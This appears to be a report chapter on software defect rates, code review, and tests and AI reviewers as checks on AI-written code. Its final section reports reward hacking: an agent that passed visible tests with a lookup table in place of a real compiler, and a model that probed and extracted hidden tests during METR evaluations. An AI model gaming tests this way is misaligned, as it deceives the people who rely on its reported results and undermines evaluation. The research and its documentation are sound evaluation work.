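A proof applies to one version of a program. After every change to seL4, a computer rechecks all the proofs and reports which ones fail, much as a test suite would. People then had to repair the failed proofs.

The time needed to repair the proofs after a code change depended more on what the change affected than on its size. Small local optimizations that took a day to write took two or three days to verify. A new system call that combined several existing ones also took a day to write, and its proof took less than a week. Adding a new kind of single-use permission for sending replies changed less than 5% of the code, but the proofs took about a person-year because the permission broke assumptions that many other proofs relied on. Adding interrupts and memory management took several person-months of design and programming, followed by one and a half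 to two person-years of verification.

Verified code avoids one common kind of maintenance, fixing implementation bugs. In a reply on the seL4 mailing list, Gerwin Klein (2015) described keeping the proofs up to date as significant work that the team could sustain, but called predicting the effort for a particular change "a bit of a black art". The proofs grew from 200,000 lines in 2009 to over 600,000 by 2017 as the team added features and properties.

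The team also had to decide which improvements to verify. It tried out new features in an experimental version of the kernel, where some waited for a long time. Passing a message between programs, a speed-critical operation, took 227 processor cycles in the verified kernel and 188 in the best unverified version. Klein and colleagues (2014) saw no fundamental obstacle to verifying the faster code, but it kept changing, and each new round of proof brought a smaller benefit. So even a team devoted to verification left its fastest code unverified. A company that changes its software every day would have faced this choice constantly.

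### Extending the numbers to a million lines

The rewrite of Bun described earlier added more than a million lines of code in 11 days. Suppose a team had tried to verify a million lines at seL4's rate, using the figure of 12 person-years for 8,700 lines. If effort grows in a straight line:

12 × (1,000,000 / 8,700) ≈ 1,400 person-years

If effort grows with the square of total size:

12 × (1,000,000 / 8,700)² ≈ 160,000 person-years

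At the 2014 price per person-year, the first figure comes to about $190 million and the second to about $22 billion.

The linear figure is based on treating the program as 115 separate kernels that never affect one another, so it leaves out the work of proving that they fit together. It also depends on a company being able to hire hundreds of people with a rare skill. The figure may be too high in other ways. Kernel code is unusually dense and interconnected, so a typical line of application code should be easier to verify. The team also expected its second kernel to take half as much proof effort as the first, which would reduce the total to about 700 person-years.

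The quadratic figure is based on the opposite assumption, that every part of the program can affect every other part. Hardly anyone builds a million-line program that way, because people couldn't understand it. The figure also extrapolates from a pattern that researchers found among individual statements to a whole program 115 times larger than seL4. If the program were split into 115 independent parts, the estimate would fall back to 1,400.

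A real project would probably have fallen between the two calculations, depending on how well its parts were separated and how much its owners wanted to prove. In 2010 Klein considered full functional correctness for systems with millions of lines "infeasible at this stage", even with well-structured code. Both calculations assume that people write the proofs, work that AI has since begun to take over.

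## How many defects does ordinary engineering leave, in human-written and AI-written code?

Because proving code correct took so much work, almost all software reached users after only review and testing, with some defects still in it. Engineers usually report these defects as defect density, the number per thousand lines of code. Steve McConnell's textbook *Code Complete* gives an industry average of about 1 to 25 defects per thousand lines for delivered software. Much of that range comes from differences in how and when people count defects.

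The seL4 proof gives an unusually full count of bugs. It exposed 144 in the C code, or about 19 per thousand lines. Users would probably have reported only some of these, because people rarely report bugs that seldom cause trouble. A bug density based on user reports is therefore a lower limit, and comparing it with one from a proof or a scanning tool makes little sense.

Defect density also depends on the programming language. Suppose a program takes 1,000 lines in C and 400 in Python, and each version contains ten mistakes. The density is 10 per thousand lines in C and 25 in Python. Capers Jones, a consultant who collected data on software projects for decades, objects in *Software Defect Origins and Removal Methods* that counting by lines penalizes high-level languages for this reason. Comparisons between people and AI have the same problem, because a model that makes as many mistakes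 as a person but uses twice as many lines will appear to have half the defect density.

Jones (2011), in *Software Defect Removal Efficiency*, gives approximate US averages from more than 13,000 projects. He counts defects per function point, a unit for how much a program does for its users. A typical project had 5 defects per function point, and 0.75 of them remained at delivery. Coding mistakes made up only 0.09 of that 0.75, while requirements and design mistakes made up 0.42. If these averages are roughly right, over half of the defects that reached customers began before anyone wrote the code. A reviewer who compares the code with a faulty design can easily miss such defects.

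### The Space Shuttle and Linux

The Space Shuttle's flight software is the standard example of how low defect density can go. The journalist Charles Fishman reported in the magazine *Fast Company* in 1996 that the last three versions, each about 420,000 lines long, had one known error each, or about 0.002 per thousand lines. He put a comparable commercial program at 5,000 errors, or 12 per thousand lines. The Shuttle group used ordinary methods, but it had about 260 people and $35 million a year for one program, and it made changes slowly and carefully, which is almost the opposite of how AI companies work.

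The Linux operating-system kernel is more typical of large software that changes quickly. In 2001, researchers at Stanford scanned it with an automatic tool and found up to seven times as many of certain faults in device drivers as in the rest of the kernel. Ten years later, Palix, Thomas and colleagues repeated the experiment on every version released from late 2003 to mid-2011 (*Faults in Linux 2.6*, 2014). They wrote their own checkers for a dozen kinds of fault, such as using memory after freeing it or failing to release a lock.

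Linux more than doubled in size over those years, while the number of these faults per line fell. Developers added faults faster than before, but they removed them slightly faster than they added them. The drivers, which had attracted attention after the first study, ended up with a lower fault rate than some other parts of the kernel.

So checking can keep up with growth, at least for simple faults that a tool can recognize. But Linux took about eight years to double, and the average fault lasted 2.5 to 3 years. Kinds of fault that were more likely to cause visible trouble didn't last as long, with some averaging about a year. Palix and colleagues also found that fault-finding tools, which Linux developers already used regularly, seemed to have had only a small effect on these faults. Such tools are little use unless someone deals with their warnings.

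### What each kind of check catches

A formal inspection is a structured review in which several people read the code in advance, then go through it together and record the defects. According to LeadDev's *Shipping faster, thinking less?* (2026), Jones's 2008 research found that formal inspections catch 60–65% of hidden defects, compared with about 30% for most forms of testing. Other figures, including others from Jones, differ a lot. The table below compares Jones's 2011 figures with those in *Code Complete*, as reproduced in the programming notes *defect detection*.

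| Check | *Code Complete*: typical (range) | Jones, 2011: average (range) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Informal review | 25% (20–35%) | 50% (35–60%) |
| Formal code inspection | 60% (45–70%) | 85% (60–96%) |
| Unit test, of one small part | 30% (15–50%) | 40% (20–50%), if automated |
| Regression test, to see whether old features still work | 25% (15–30%) | 35% (35–45%) |
| System test, of the whole program | 40% (25–55%) | 42% (27–55%) |

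In both columns, a formal inspection catches more defects than any one of these tests, and no single step catches them all. The columns differ on what share of defects inspection catches. A check that catches 60% of defects leaves nearly three times as many in the code as one that catches 85%.

These figures are also old. The *Code Complete* table draws on publications from 1986, 1996 and 2002, and Jones's measurements go back to IBM in the 1970s. The often-cited 30% may have begun as a rule of thumb. Graham (2010), a software-testing specialist, traced it to a 1995 magazine column by Jones, which gave 30% as a rough estimate for every review, inspection or test step, without separating inspection from testing.

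Jones's method probably overstates the share of defects that checks catch. It counts the defects that a team finds before release, adds those that customers report in the next 90 days, and treats the total as all the defects. If the team found 90 and customers reported 10, the method gives a figure of 90%. If another 20 turned up a year later, the true figure would be 75%. The Linux faults lasted years on average, so a 90-day count could easily miss many defects.

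Jones's average for static analysis, also 85%, is especially hard to apply generally. In the study of AI-generated code described earlier, six static analysis tools together missed 97.8% of the proven vulnerabilities. Both figures could be correct for the defects they cover, since a tool may be excellent at finding unused variables but poor at finding security holes. A team therefore can't assume that a scanner will remove 85% of the defects in its code.

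In most teams today, one colleague reads the pull request. This is not a formal inspection, so the informal row is probably the best guide, and a plausible figure is between 25% and 50%.

### How fast people can read code

Reviewers catch fewer defects when they hurry. In 2009, Chris Kemerer and Mark Paulk studied reviews of small programs that engineers had written in a training course. Reviewers who read no more than 200 lines an hour found more than half of the defects. SmartBear, a company that sells review software, studied about 2,500 reviews at Cisco in 2006. It recommended reading no more than 400 lines at a time, staying below 500 lines an hour, and stopping after 60 to 90 minutes.

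Neither study gives a daily limit, which depends on how long a person can concentrate. If a reviewer reads closely for three hours a day at 200 lines an hour, they cover 600 lines. Four hours at 500 lines an hour gives 2,000, the generous rate used earlier for Bun's million-line rewrite. At 600 lines a day, one person would need about 1,700 working days, or almost seven years, to read the rewrite.

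Formal inspection is slower because several people read the same lines. If four people each read the same 200 lines in an hour, the team covers 50 lines per person-hour, not counting the meeting. At three hours a day, that is 150 lines per person.

All of these rates are approximate, and they come from human-written code, mostly from before 2010. Familiar, repetitive code takes less time to inspect than a subtle algorithm. Even after many years of using inspections, NASA was still revising its rules of thumb for them in 2008, when *Interim Report on Heuristics about Inspection Parameters* (Shull and Seaman, 2008) compared those rules with data from old and recent projects.

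Suppose an engineer used to merge 100 lines of code a day and now merges 800, in line with the eightfold rise at Anthropic. At 200 lines an hour, a colleague who used to spend half an hour a day reading that code would now need four hours.

### How successive checks combine

Teams reach higher catch rates by using several checks in a row, each of which works on the defects that the previous one missed. For example, take code with 10 defects per thousand lines and use the typical rates from *Code Complete*:

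| Step | Share caught | Defects left per thousand lines |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Before checking | – | 10 |
| Formal inspection | 60% | 10 × 0.4 = 4 |
| Unit test | 30% | 4 × 0.7 = 2.8 |
| System test | 40% | 2.8 × 0.6 = 1.68 |

Together the three checks catch 83.2%, though none of them alone catches more than 60%. In general, if the checks catch shares c₁, c₂ and c₃, the combined share is

c = 1 − (1 − c₁)(1 − c₂)(1 − c₃)

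The formula assumes that the checks are independent, so that a defect missed by the inspection is no harder than any other for the tests to catch. In practice, some defects are hard for every check to catch. Suppose 3 of the 10 come from a misunderstanding shared by the programmer, the reviewer and the testers, so none of them can find those defects. The three checks, each used alone, might still catch 60%, 30% and 40% of the ten, but all of their catches would come from the other seven. About 0.24 defects from those seven would get through all three checks. Adding the 3 that nobody can find leaves about 3.2 defects per thousand lines, nearly twice the 1.7 expected if the checks were independent.

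Repairs also introduce new defects. Jones assumes in one example that 7% of repairs do so, which would raise the 1.68 in the table to about 2.0. The example follows a program with 5,000 defects through four kinds of testing and ends with 613 at delivery. But the published arithmetic mostly subtracts the new defects from the running total instead of adding them. With that mistake corrected, about 835 remain.

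In a second example, a better-run project starts with 4,500 defects. Its team inspects the design and code before testing and delivers 76 defects, or about 91 with the same correction. That is about a ninth as many as the first project delivers, so Jones's main conclusion still holds. But both examples are calculated from assumed catch rates, not from the records of particular projects.

### AI-written code in public projects

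Researchers have compared AI and human code in several ways since 2025, with mixed results. *Who Finishes the Job?* (Takerngsaksiri, Duong and Barnett, 2026), the most careful study of AI code after it is added to a project, found that it needed fixing more often than human code. The study followed changes that five agents (OpenAI Codex, GitHub Copilot, Devin, Cursor and Claude Code) made to popular open-source projects from December 2024 to July 2025.

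The researchers looked for later changes that were labeled as fixes and edited the same files within 30 days. People often edit the same file for unrelated reasons, so the researchers had an AI model, Claude Opus 4.8, judge whether each candidate repaired the earlier change. They then compared a sample of its answers with a person's. When the model judged a change to be a direct fix, the person agreed 90% of the time.

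In the period covered by both the human and AI data, 3.68% of merged agent changes needed a verified fix, compared with 2.34% of human ones. Within the same projects, the odds of needing a fix were 1.62 times as high for agent changes (95% confidence interval 1.10 to 2.39). The interval is wide because only 74 agent changes and 95 human ones in the comparison needed a fix.

The higher rate of fixes after merging could have causes other than worse code from the agents. If people reviewed agent changes less carefully, more defects would have escaped even if the code was equally good. People may also fix small problems sooner when an agent can do the work, and 69.6% of the verified fixes to agent changes came from the same agent that wrote the change. On the other hand, a 30-day window misses defects that people notice later.

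*How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (Mazloomzadeh, Morovati and Khomh, 2026) reached a more favorable conclusion about the same five agents. It compared 2,275 merged agent changes with 2,275 human ones in Python projects, using data up to November 2025. The agent changes introduced bugs at a similar or slightly lower rate. The study divided each project's period of agent use into four parts and found a statistically significant difference only in the last, where the difference favored the agents but was negligible in size.

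Their method was less precise, though. They identified bug fixes by looking for words such as "fix" or "fail" in the descriptions of changes, then used an algorithm to trace the corrected lines back to the change that had introduced them. A change described as a "fix" may not correct a bug, and the last person to edit a line may not have caused the problem. Takerngsaksiri's team checked whether each fix really corrected the earlier change and compared people with agents within the same projects, so their result deserves more weight. The difference they found is still modest, between one and two extra fixes per hundred changes.

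Both studies took their agent changes from the same public collection of pull requests, which is a poor sample of some tools. Khosravani and Mockus (2026), in *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source*, searched more than 180 million code repositories for traces of AI agents and found that counting pull requests misses 79% of the projects whose commits show use of Claude Code. Of the 6,774 agent changes that Takerngsaksiri's team collected, only 130 came from Claude Code. The evidence is therefore weakest for Claude Code, the tool that matters most at Anthropic.

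### What scanning tools find

*A Large-Scale Comprehensive Measurement of AI-Generated Code in Real-World Repositories* (Mao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) scanned AI and human code with the same tools. It found the AI code by searching GitHub for comments such as "generated by ChatGPT" and working out which functions or files each comment described. It compared this code with human code of similar size from the same project and language, written before the project's first known use of AI.

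CodeQL, a static analyzer, raised 10.04 alerts per thousand lines of AI code and 13.56 per thousand lines of human code. The rates of high-risk alerts were almost identical, at 0.514 and 0.52. Many of the other alerts were for unused code, which is often harmless. Two categories of unused code made up 44.6% of the alerts for AI code and 51% for human code. Without them, the rates would be roughly 5.6 and 6.6, so AI code would have about 16% fewer alerts than human code, rather than 26% fewer.

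The code's revision history was less favorable to AI. Over 90 days, AI-assisted changes needed more follow-up edits and took longer to stabilize than matched human changes, although the two differed little in the first week. Mao and colleagues studied mostly ChatGPT code, and only code that someone had chosen to keep and label. Developers may have discarded the worst output or corrected it before saving it.

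Improta, Liguori and Cotroneo (2026), in *What is the Difference Between Me and You?*, removed that human selection by generating new code. They took 787,562 human-written functions in Python, Java and C, and asked three AI models to write each one again from its description. The models were DeepSeek-Coder, Qwen2.5-Coder and an OpenAI model (GPT-3.5 for Python and Java, gpt-oss-20B for C). All are much weaker than the models AI companies use today.

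The AI functions were about half as long as the human ones. In Python and Java, they had more security findings than the human code, and more severe ones, but in C they had fewer serious memory errors. Improta and colleagues think the models probably left out useful work, such as handling errors and checking inputs. A count of faults per line can easily overlook a missing check, because that defect doesn't belong to any particular line. The models also saw only a short description of each function, while the human programmers knew the rest of the program.

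The same researchers tested a newer and much stronger model, Claude Opus 4.8, on 600 tasks. Their tools found defects in its answers to about two thirds of the tasks and security problems in about one third. These are not normal defect rates for Opus 4.8, because the researchers built the benchmark from functions especially prone to such problems. But the model still produced some of the same kinds of fault on these difficult cases.

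Some frequently quoted figures are even less useful for comparing AI with people, because they include no human comparison. *Securing AI-Generated Code* (2026) cites one finding that 45% of AI-written samples failed security tests, with no improvement in newer and larger models, and another that 12.1% of AI-attributed files on GitHub contained a detectable weakness. Both findings are good reasons to check AI-written code, but people write insecure code too.

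Bug fixes written by AI agents can introduce new problems even when they pass review. *Beyond Bug Fixes* (Cynthia, Muttakin and Roy, 2026) scanned 1,210 agent-written fixes that Python projects had accepted. Most of the new problems were "code smells", signs of poor design that make code harder to maintain. Bugs were less common but often severe. *Debt Behind the AI Boom* (2026) tracked similar problems over time and found that 22.7% of those introduced by AI were still present in the projects' latest versions.

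*Echoes of AI* (2025) tested whether AI-assisted code is harder for other people to work with. Some programmers added a feature to a Java program with AI help, and others did so without it. New programmers were then randomly assigned one of the resulting programs to extend without AI. Overall, the study found no significant difference in how long this took or in the quality of the code. This is reassuring about AI as an assistant to an attentive programmer, but it is only weak evidence about agents that write most of a codebase themselves.

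### Changes that pass the tests but fail review

METR (2026) studied whether AI code that passes automated tests is good enough for a real project. It used SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark that gives a model a real problem report from an open-source project and runs tests on the model's solution. Four maintainers from three of the projects reviewed 296 AI-written changes without knowing whether a person or an AI had written them. The changes came from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.

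Reviewers disagree even about good code, so METR also gave the maintainers 47 human-written changes that the projects had accepted. The maintainers approved only 68% of them. METR divided each model's approval rate by this 68% baseline, so a model with 34% approval would score 50%.

Even with this adjustment, about half of the AI changes that passed the tests would not have been merged. On average, the models' adjusted approval rates were 24 percentage points below their scores on the automated tests. Some rejected changes did not solve the problem or broke other code. Others worked but were too wordy or ignored the project's standards, so the rejection rate does not measure defects alone.

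The comparison put the models at a disadvantage because each had a single attempt, while a human developer can usually respond to a reviewer's comments and try again. METR therefore does not claim that the models were incapable of writing acceptable changes. The comparison also favored the models in one way, because the maintainers ignored any lack of new tests. The maintainers worked without their usual automatic checks. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025.

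The 68% baseline means that maintainers rejected almost a third of the human changes their own projects had previously accepted. They still rated the average human change as about 90% of the way to being ready, so many of the disagreements were probably about finishing touches. But if two competent reviewers can disagree about whether to accept the same change, one reviewer's approval is fairly weak evidence that it has no defects.

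### What Anthropic's staff think

The most recent comparison, which Anthropic reported in June 2026, is based on the views of staff who work with the code every day. Many thought Claude's code was still worse than human code at the company in late 2025 but roughly as good by mid-2026, though not everyone agreed. The company expected Claude's code to be better than human code within a year.

This opinion mainly concerned whether another engineer could understand the code and build on it. On whether the code works, Anthropic pointed out that staff corrected Claude or took over from it less and less often. On the most open-ended tasks, Claude's success rate rose by 50 percentage points in six months, to 76% in May 2026. However, another copy of Claude judged whether each session had succeeded, and it considered only the session itself, so a defect that appeared weeks later would not count. Anthropic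 has not published a defect density for its human-written or AI-written code.

The staff are skilled engineers who have seen far more of Claude's recent code than any outside researcher, but they work for the company that sells Claude. Their view fits the other evidence, in which newer models generally do better, but a measurement would be much more convincing.

The comparisons range from slightly fewer problems in AI code than in human code to about 60% more, and they measure different things. None of them covers the strongest models of late 2026. A reasonable starting assumption is that those models' code has the same defect density as human code, though the true figure could be higher or lower.

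### Eight times as much code

In the earlier example, 100,000 lines of code contained 1,000 defects, and checks that caught 90% of them missed 100. If a company writes eight times as much code with the same defect density, the same checks miss 800 of the 8,000 defects. To still miss only 100, the checks would have to catch 7,900 of the 8,000, or 98.75%.

The general rule is that the share of defects that escape must fall by the same factor as the number of defects rises:

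new escape share = old escape share / (growth in volume × change in density)

If code volume grows eightfold and AI code has the same defect density as human code, the checks can miss only 10% / 8 = 1.25% of defects, so they have to catch 98.75%. If AI code has half the density, they have to catch 97.5%. If it has 1.6 times the density, roughly the difference Takerngsaksiri's team found in follow-up fixes, they have to catch 99.2%. Lower density helps, but halving it would not offset an eightfold rise in volume.

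To go from 90% to 98.75%, the company has to catch seven out of every eight defects that its checks currently miss. If the checks were independent, the company would need to add three that each caught half of the remaining defects, or six that each caught 30%. Jones put the US average for all checks together at about 85% in 2011, and the highest rate observed at about 99%. A typical company would therefore have to become nearly as good as the best in Jones's data, while handling eight times as much code.

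Adding one formal inspection that caught 60% of the 800 escaped defects would leave 320, still more than three times the original number. Each inspector would have to read 800,000 lines, which takes 4,000 hours at 200 lines an hour, or about two years of full-time work.

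## Can tests and AI reviewers replace human reading?

Because inspecting 800,000 lines would take two years, AI companies now give much of the reading to AI reviewers and rely on tests for much of the rest. Tests can replace most human reading when there is a trusted source of right answers. AI reviewers catch a useful share of the bugs that people miss, but adding more of them helps less than one might expect because they tend to miss the same bugs.

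### How an AI reviewer works

An AI reviewer reads the code change proposed in a pull request and posts comments on any bugs it finds. The change's author, who may be a person or an AI agent, then fixes the problem or dismisses the comment. *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025) describes the reviewer that OpenAI trained as part of its coding agent, Codex. Unlike most earlier AI reviewers, which saw little more than the changed lines, it can search the whole codebase and run code, so it can detect, for example, that a change breaks a function in another file. With this access it caught more serious bugs and raised fewer false alarms.

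The share of real bugs that a reviewer finds is its recall, and the share of its comments that are correct is its precision. Telling a reviewer to report every possible issue raises recall but lowers precision. OpenAI deliberately gave up some recall, because developers stop using a tool that wastes their time. It wants the reviewer to post a comment only if the expected benefit is positive:

P(correct) × cost saved − cost of checking the comment − P(wrong) × cost of a false alarm

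Suppose a bug would waste 60 minutes, checking a comment takes 10, and a false alarm wastes another 20. Checking a comment with an 80% chance of being right saves 34 minutes on average, while checking one with a 20% chance loses 14. Checking saves time on average when the chance is above 37.5%. If the bug would waste 60 hours, that threshold drops below 1%. A reviewer tuned for everyday convenience will omit many doubtful comments that would be worth checking in critical code. OpenAI lets developers adjust this tuning for different parts of a codebase.

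By October 2025, the reviewer was handling every pull request inside OpenAI and over 100,000 a day from outside. Authors changed their code in response to 52.7% of its comments. It commented on 36% of the pull requests written entirely by Codex. Of those comments, 46% led to a change, compared with 53% of its comments on human-written code.

These rates are only a rough guide to precision, because an author can ignore a correct comment. In a talk with the same title, Trębacz (2025) recalled rejecting a comment, then realizing it was right after an hour of close study. The rates also leave out bugs the reviewer missed.

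OpenAI measured recall on a set of known bugs. The reviewer found more of them in human-written code than in Codex-written code, and its recall on Codex's code fell faster when it had less computing time. One possible reason is that the same underlying model writes and reviews the code. The test was also easier than real review in one respect, because an earlier AI reviewer had flagged every bug in it and people had then confirmed them, so it contained no bugs that only a person had noticed.

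Anthropic has a more direct estimate of what AI review adds. It looked back at incidents on claude.ai, its chatbot site, and found that its Claude reviewer would have stopped about a third of the bugs responsible from being released if it had read every code change. This is encouraging because all of those bugs had already got past skilled engineers and the checks in use at the time. But Anthropic did not publish the number of bugs or the rate of false alarms, and bugs that cause outages may be easier to recognize than ones that give wrong results without any visible failure.

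### Adding more reviewers

In the earlier example, eight times as much code raised the number of escaped defects from 100 to 800. An AI reviewer that caught a third of them would leave about 533. A second reviewer that independently caught a third of the remainder would leave about 356. Six such independent reviewers would leave about 70, which is fewer than the original 100.

As with the successive checks in the previous section, the result changes a lot if some defects are invisible to all the reviewers. The last column below assumes that 30% of defects are invisible to all of them, and that each reviewer still catches a third of all defects.

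| Number of reviewers | Defects left if reviewers are independent | Defects left if 30% are invisible to all |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 44% | 49% |
| 3 | 30% | 40% |
| 6 | 9% | 31% |

With the shared blind spot, six reviewers miss about 250 of the 800 defects, and no number of reviewers can get below 240. The first reviewer works equally well in both columns, so a company can't tell from one reviewer's results whether its reviewers share a blind spot.

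Engineers met the same problem long before AI. In N-version programming, several teams write the same program separately, and the versions vote on each answer. The method works best if the versions fail independently. Knight and Leveson tested this assumption in 1986 in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. They had 27 students at two universities each write a program that decides whether to launch a missile interceptor, then ran each version on a million random inputs. The programs were individually very reliable, but two or more failed on the same input far more often than they would have if their failures were independent.

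*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with AI agents in place of the students. Five agent systems, using 23 models and three programming languages, produced 48 programs that passed a first round of tests. Of these, 27 made no mistakes on the million inputs. But there were 429 inputs on which at least two programs failed, compared with about 115 expected if failures were independent. Some programs written by different agents in different languages failed on exactly the same inputs.

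Most of the shared failures came from one mistake in geometry. The program had to decide whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size. Many versions calculated the circle that passes through all three points, which can be much larger than the smallest circle that contains them. If the points lie almost in a straight line, for example, the circle through all three is enormous, but a circle as wide as the distance between the two outermost points would contain them.

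Voting still reduced the average number of failures, from 387 for single programs to 131 for groups of three, and 68% of the groups had none. The groups that did fail averaged about 416 failures each, with a maximum of 419. This suggests that voting removed nearly all the failures caused by mistakes in only one program, but almost none of those caused by the main shared mistake.

Ron and colleagues studied only one program, but a broader experiment gave a similar result. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) tested twelve models on 224 programming-contest problems. Voting among three solutions achieved only 43% of the improvement that independent failures would have allowed, and voting among five achieved 44%. When the same model wrote all the solutions, the figures were 27% and 24%. Changing the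 prompt made almost no difference. Failures overlapped even more on edge cases, such as the largest permitted input, where a second opinion would be most useful. However, most of the twelve models were small or old.

### Do AI reviewers miss the same things?

The experiments above are about writing code, and reviewing it might be different. *Bigger Isn't Always Better* (2026) compared five AI reviewers on 150 code samples. All five found something in 55 of the samples, and none found anything in 19. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) studied a different kind of judging task and found that a panel of nine AI judges was equivalent to only about 2.2 independent ones. All nine were wrong on 51 items (5.1%), but fewer than one such item would be expected if their errors were independent.

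By contrast, *SWR-Bench* (2025) found that different models, and even repeated runs of the same model, caught quite different sets of real defects, and that merging several reviews improved the results. Both findings can be true. Another run may catch a bug that a reviewer missed by chance, but probably not one it missed because it doesn't understand the problem. The second and third reviews should therefore help noticeably and later ones much less. Each extra reviewer also adds false alarms that someone has to sort out.

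A company could use reviewers from different developers in the hope that their errors differ. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula for how much this helps. If two reviewers miss shares p₁ and p₂ of the bugs, and the correlation between their misses is ρ, the share that both miss is

p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

The first term is the overlap expected if errors were independent, and the second is the extra overlap. In their experiment, which used factual claims instead of code, pairing models from different families lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. That share rose slightly when they used a different method to read the models' judgments.

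The formula shows why the benefit is so small. Suppose two code reviewers each miss two thirds of the bugs. If their errors were independent, 44% of the bugs would get past both. A correlation of 0.36 raises that to 52%, and reducing the correlation to 0.26 lowers it only to 50%. Better reviewers would help much more. If each missed half the bugs, 34% would get past both, even at a correlation of 0.36.

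It is unclear whether the reviewers' errors will become more or less alike as models improve. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, and more often when they were more accurate. But Nogueira and colleagues found that for code, stronger models' failures differed more from those of other models.

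An AI reviewer may also rate code like its own too highly. A 2024 study by Panickssery and colleagues, cited by Gorbett and colleagues, found that AI judges prefer their own output. If this bias extends to code review, it would matter most where the same model writes and reviews the code.

Human readers may be valuable partly because they make different mistakes from AI reviewers. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) cites a 2025 study in which the errors of AI-written checks clustered tightly, while human errors were widely spread. People and AI can also correct each other. *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* (2026) cites earlier work in which AI critics caught more bugs than unaided people but also reported bugs that did not exist. A person working with the AI reported fewer of these false bugs than the AI alone. A company that has people read only a small part of its code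 could therefore still benefit, especially if they read the parts where a shared AI mistake would do the most harm.

### When tests are enough

Tests come closest to replacing human reading when there is an oracle, which is a way to tell whether a program's output is correct. Differential testing runs two programs that should behave identically on the same input and reports any difference in their outputs. This works well for translations such as Bun's, because the old version serves as the oracle and people only have to look at where the new version differs from it.

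The number of tests strongly affects whether they catch a fault. In the missile experiment, the first round ran each program on 200 random inputs and compared its outputs with a reference program's. All 48 programs passed, although 21 were faulty. A program that fails on 419 inputs in a million has about a 92% chance of passing 200 random tests, but it is almost certain to fail at least one of a million. The extra tests take computing time but no additional human reading.

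The number of tests limits how reliable a program can be shown to be. If a program passes N random tests without failing, one can be 95% confident that its failure rate is below about 3/N. A million passes therefore support a claim of at most three failures per million inputs, provided that real use resembles the random inputs. That rate is low enough for most software, but Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that statistical methods cannot establish the much lower rates that life-critical systems need. They add that combining several versions of a program does not avoid the problem, because experiments cannot show that the versions fail independently at those rates.

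An oracle can also be wrong, or can settle a question that the specification left open. In the missile experiment, some programs calculated an angle by a different method from the reference program's. The two methods were equivalent in exact arithmetic but gave different answers in very close cases. The researchers counted those cases as failures, although the specification did not make clear which method to use. When a company ports old software, testing the new version against the old one will tend to preserve the old version's bugs.

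New features and much research code have no old version to compare with, so someone has to write the tests from a description of what the program should do. An AI can then write code that passes the tests but doesn't fit the description.

### Passing the tests without doing the job

AI developers train many coding models by reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for succeeding at a task. If the reward depends on passing tests, the training may favor any method that passes them, including ones nobody intended. NIST, the US standards agency, calls this problem "reward hacking".

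*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) measured how far AI agents' test results overstate the quality of their code. The researchers gave agents 30 large programming tasks, from a data parser of about 1,500 lines to an operating-system kernel of about 110,000. Each agent had a written specification and visible tests, which mostly covered one feature at a time. The researchers then ran hidden tests that combined the same features, as a real user would. A correct program should pass both sets, so they measured the overstatement as the difference between the two pass rates.

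The agents passed nearly all the visible tests, but the gap grew with the size of the task. Zhao and colleagues fitted a line to the 90th percentile of the gap, which only the worst tenth of runs exceeded, and it rose by about 27 percentage points for every tenfold increase in code. The largest gap was 21 points on tasks under 10,000 lines and 100 points on tasks over 25,000. The trend is loose (R² of 0.21) because some small programs have tricky interactions and some large ones split easily into separate parts.

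In the most extreme example, Codex had to write a compiler for the C programming language. It ran the visible test programs through an existing compiler and saved the results in a 2,900-line lookup table. This "compiler" passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones. An earlier attempt in the same run had produced a real compiler that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones, but the automatic search kept the fake because it scored higher on the visible tests. Anyone who glanced at the code would have seen that it only looked up saved answers.

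Deliberate tricks like this were rare. More often, an agent wrote features separately and never made them work together. One database program passed every visible test but only 35% of the hidden ones, because its code for grouping results could not use columns from a joined table. Zhao and colleagues count all such gaps as reward hacking. Many look more like ordinary failure at a difficult task, but they mislead someone relying on the visible tests just as much.

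Adding visible tests that combined features cut the gap on the database task from 35 points to 9, but the gap on the compiler task grew by 25 points. Human guidance did not remove the problem either. Zhao and colleagues tested a 186,000-line C compiler that Claude Opus 4.6 had written under human supervision. It passed all of a standard suite of more than 900 test programs, but only 83.3% of the hidden tests. Most of its failures came from accepting invalid programs, which the standard suite never tested. Someone who knows compilers could have noticed the missing kind of test without reading all the code.

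An earlier version of the same research tested agents on a task closer to the work of AI companies, speeding up small programs for AI chips. The researchers then put the resulting programs into full training runs. In 73.8% of cases, the program was faster by itself but did not improve the full run. Some of these speedups may have been real but too small relative to the full run to matter. But the share of misleading gains grew as the agents kept optimizing, from 26.4% after 10 steps to 57.8% after 100. Asking the agents to check their own work for reward hacking helped in some settings, but on a second set of tasks it sometimes made the problem worse.

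Hidden tests work only if the AI cannot get at them. METR (2026) ran into this problem when it tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a human, that the model completes with a 50% success rate. In one task, Sol used its intermediate submissions to reveal information about the hidden tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR detected cheating more often with Sol than with any other public model it had evaluated in the same setup.

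The result depended heavily on how METR counted these attempts:

| Treatment of detected cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Count it as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave those attempts out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | Beyond METR's reliable range |

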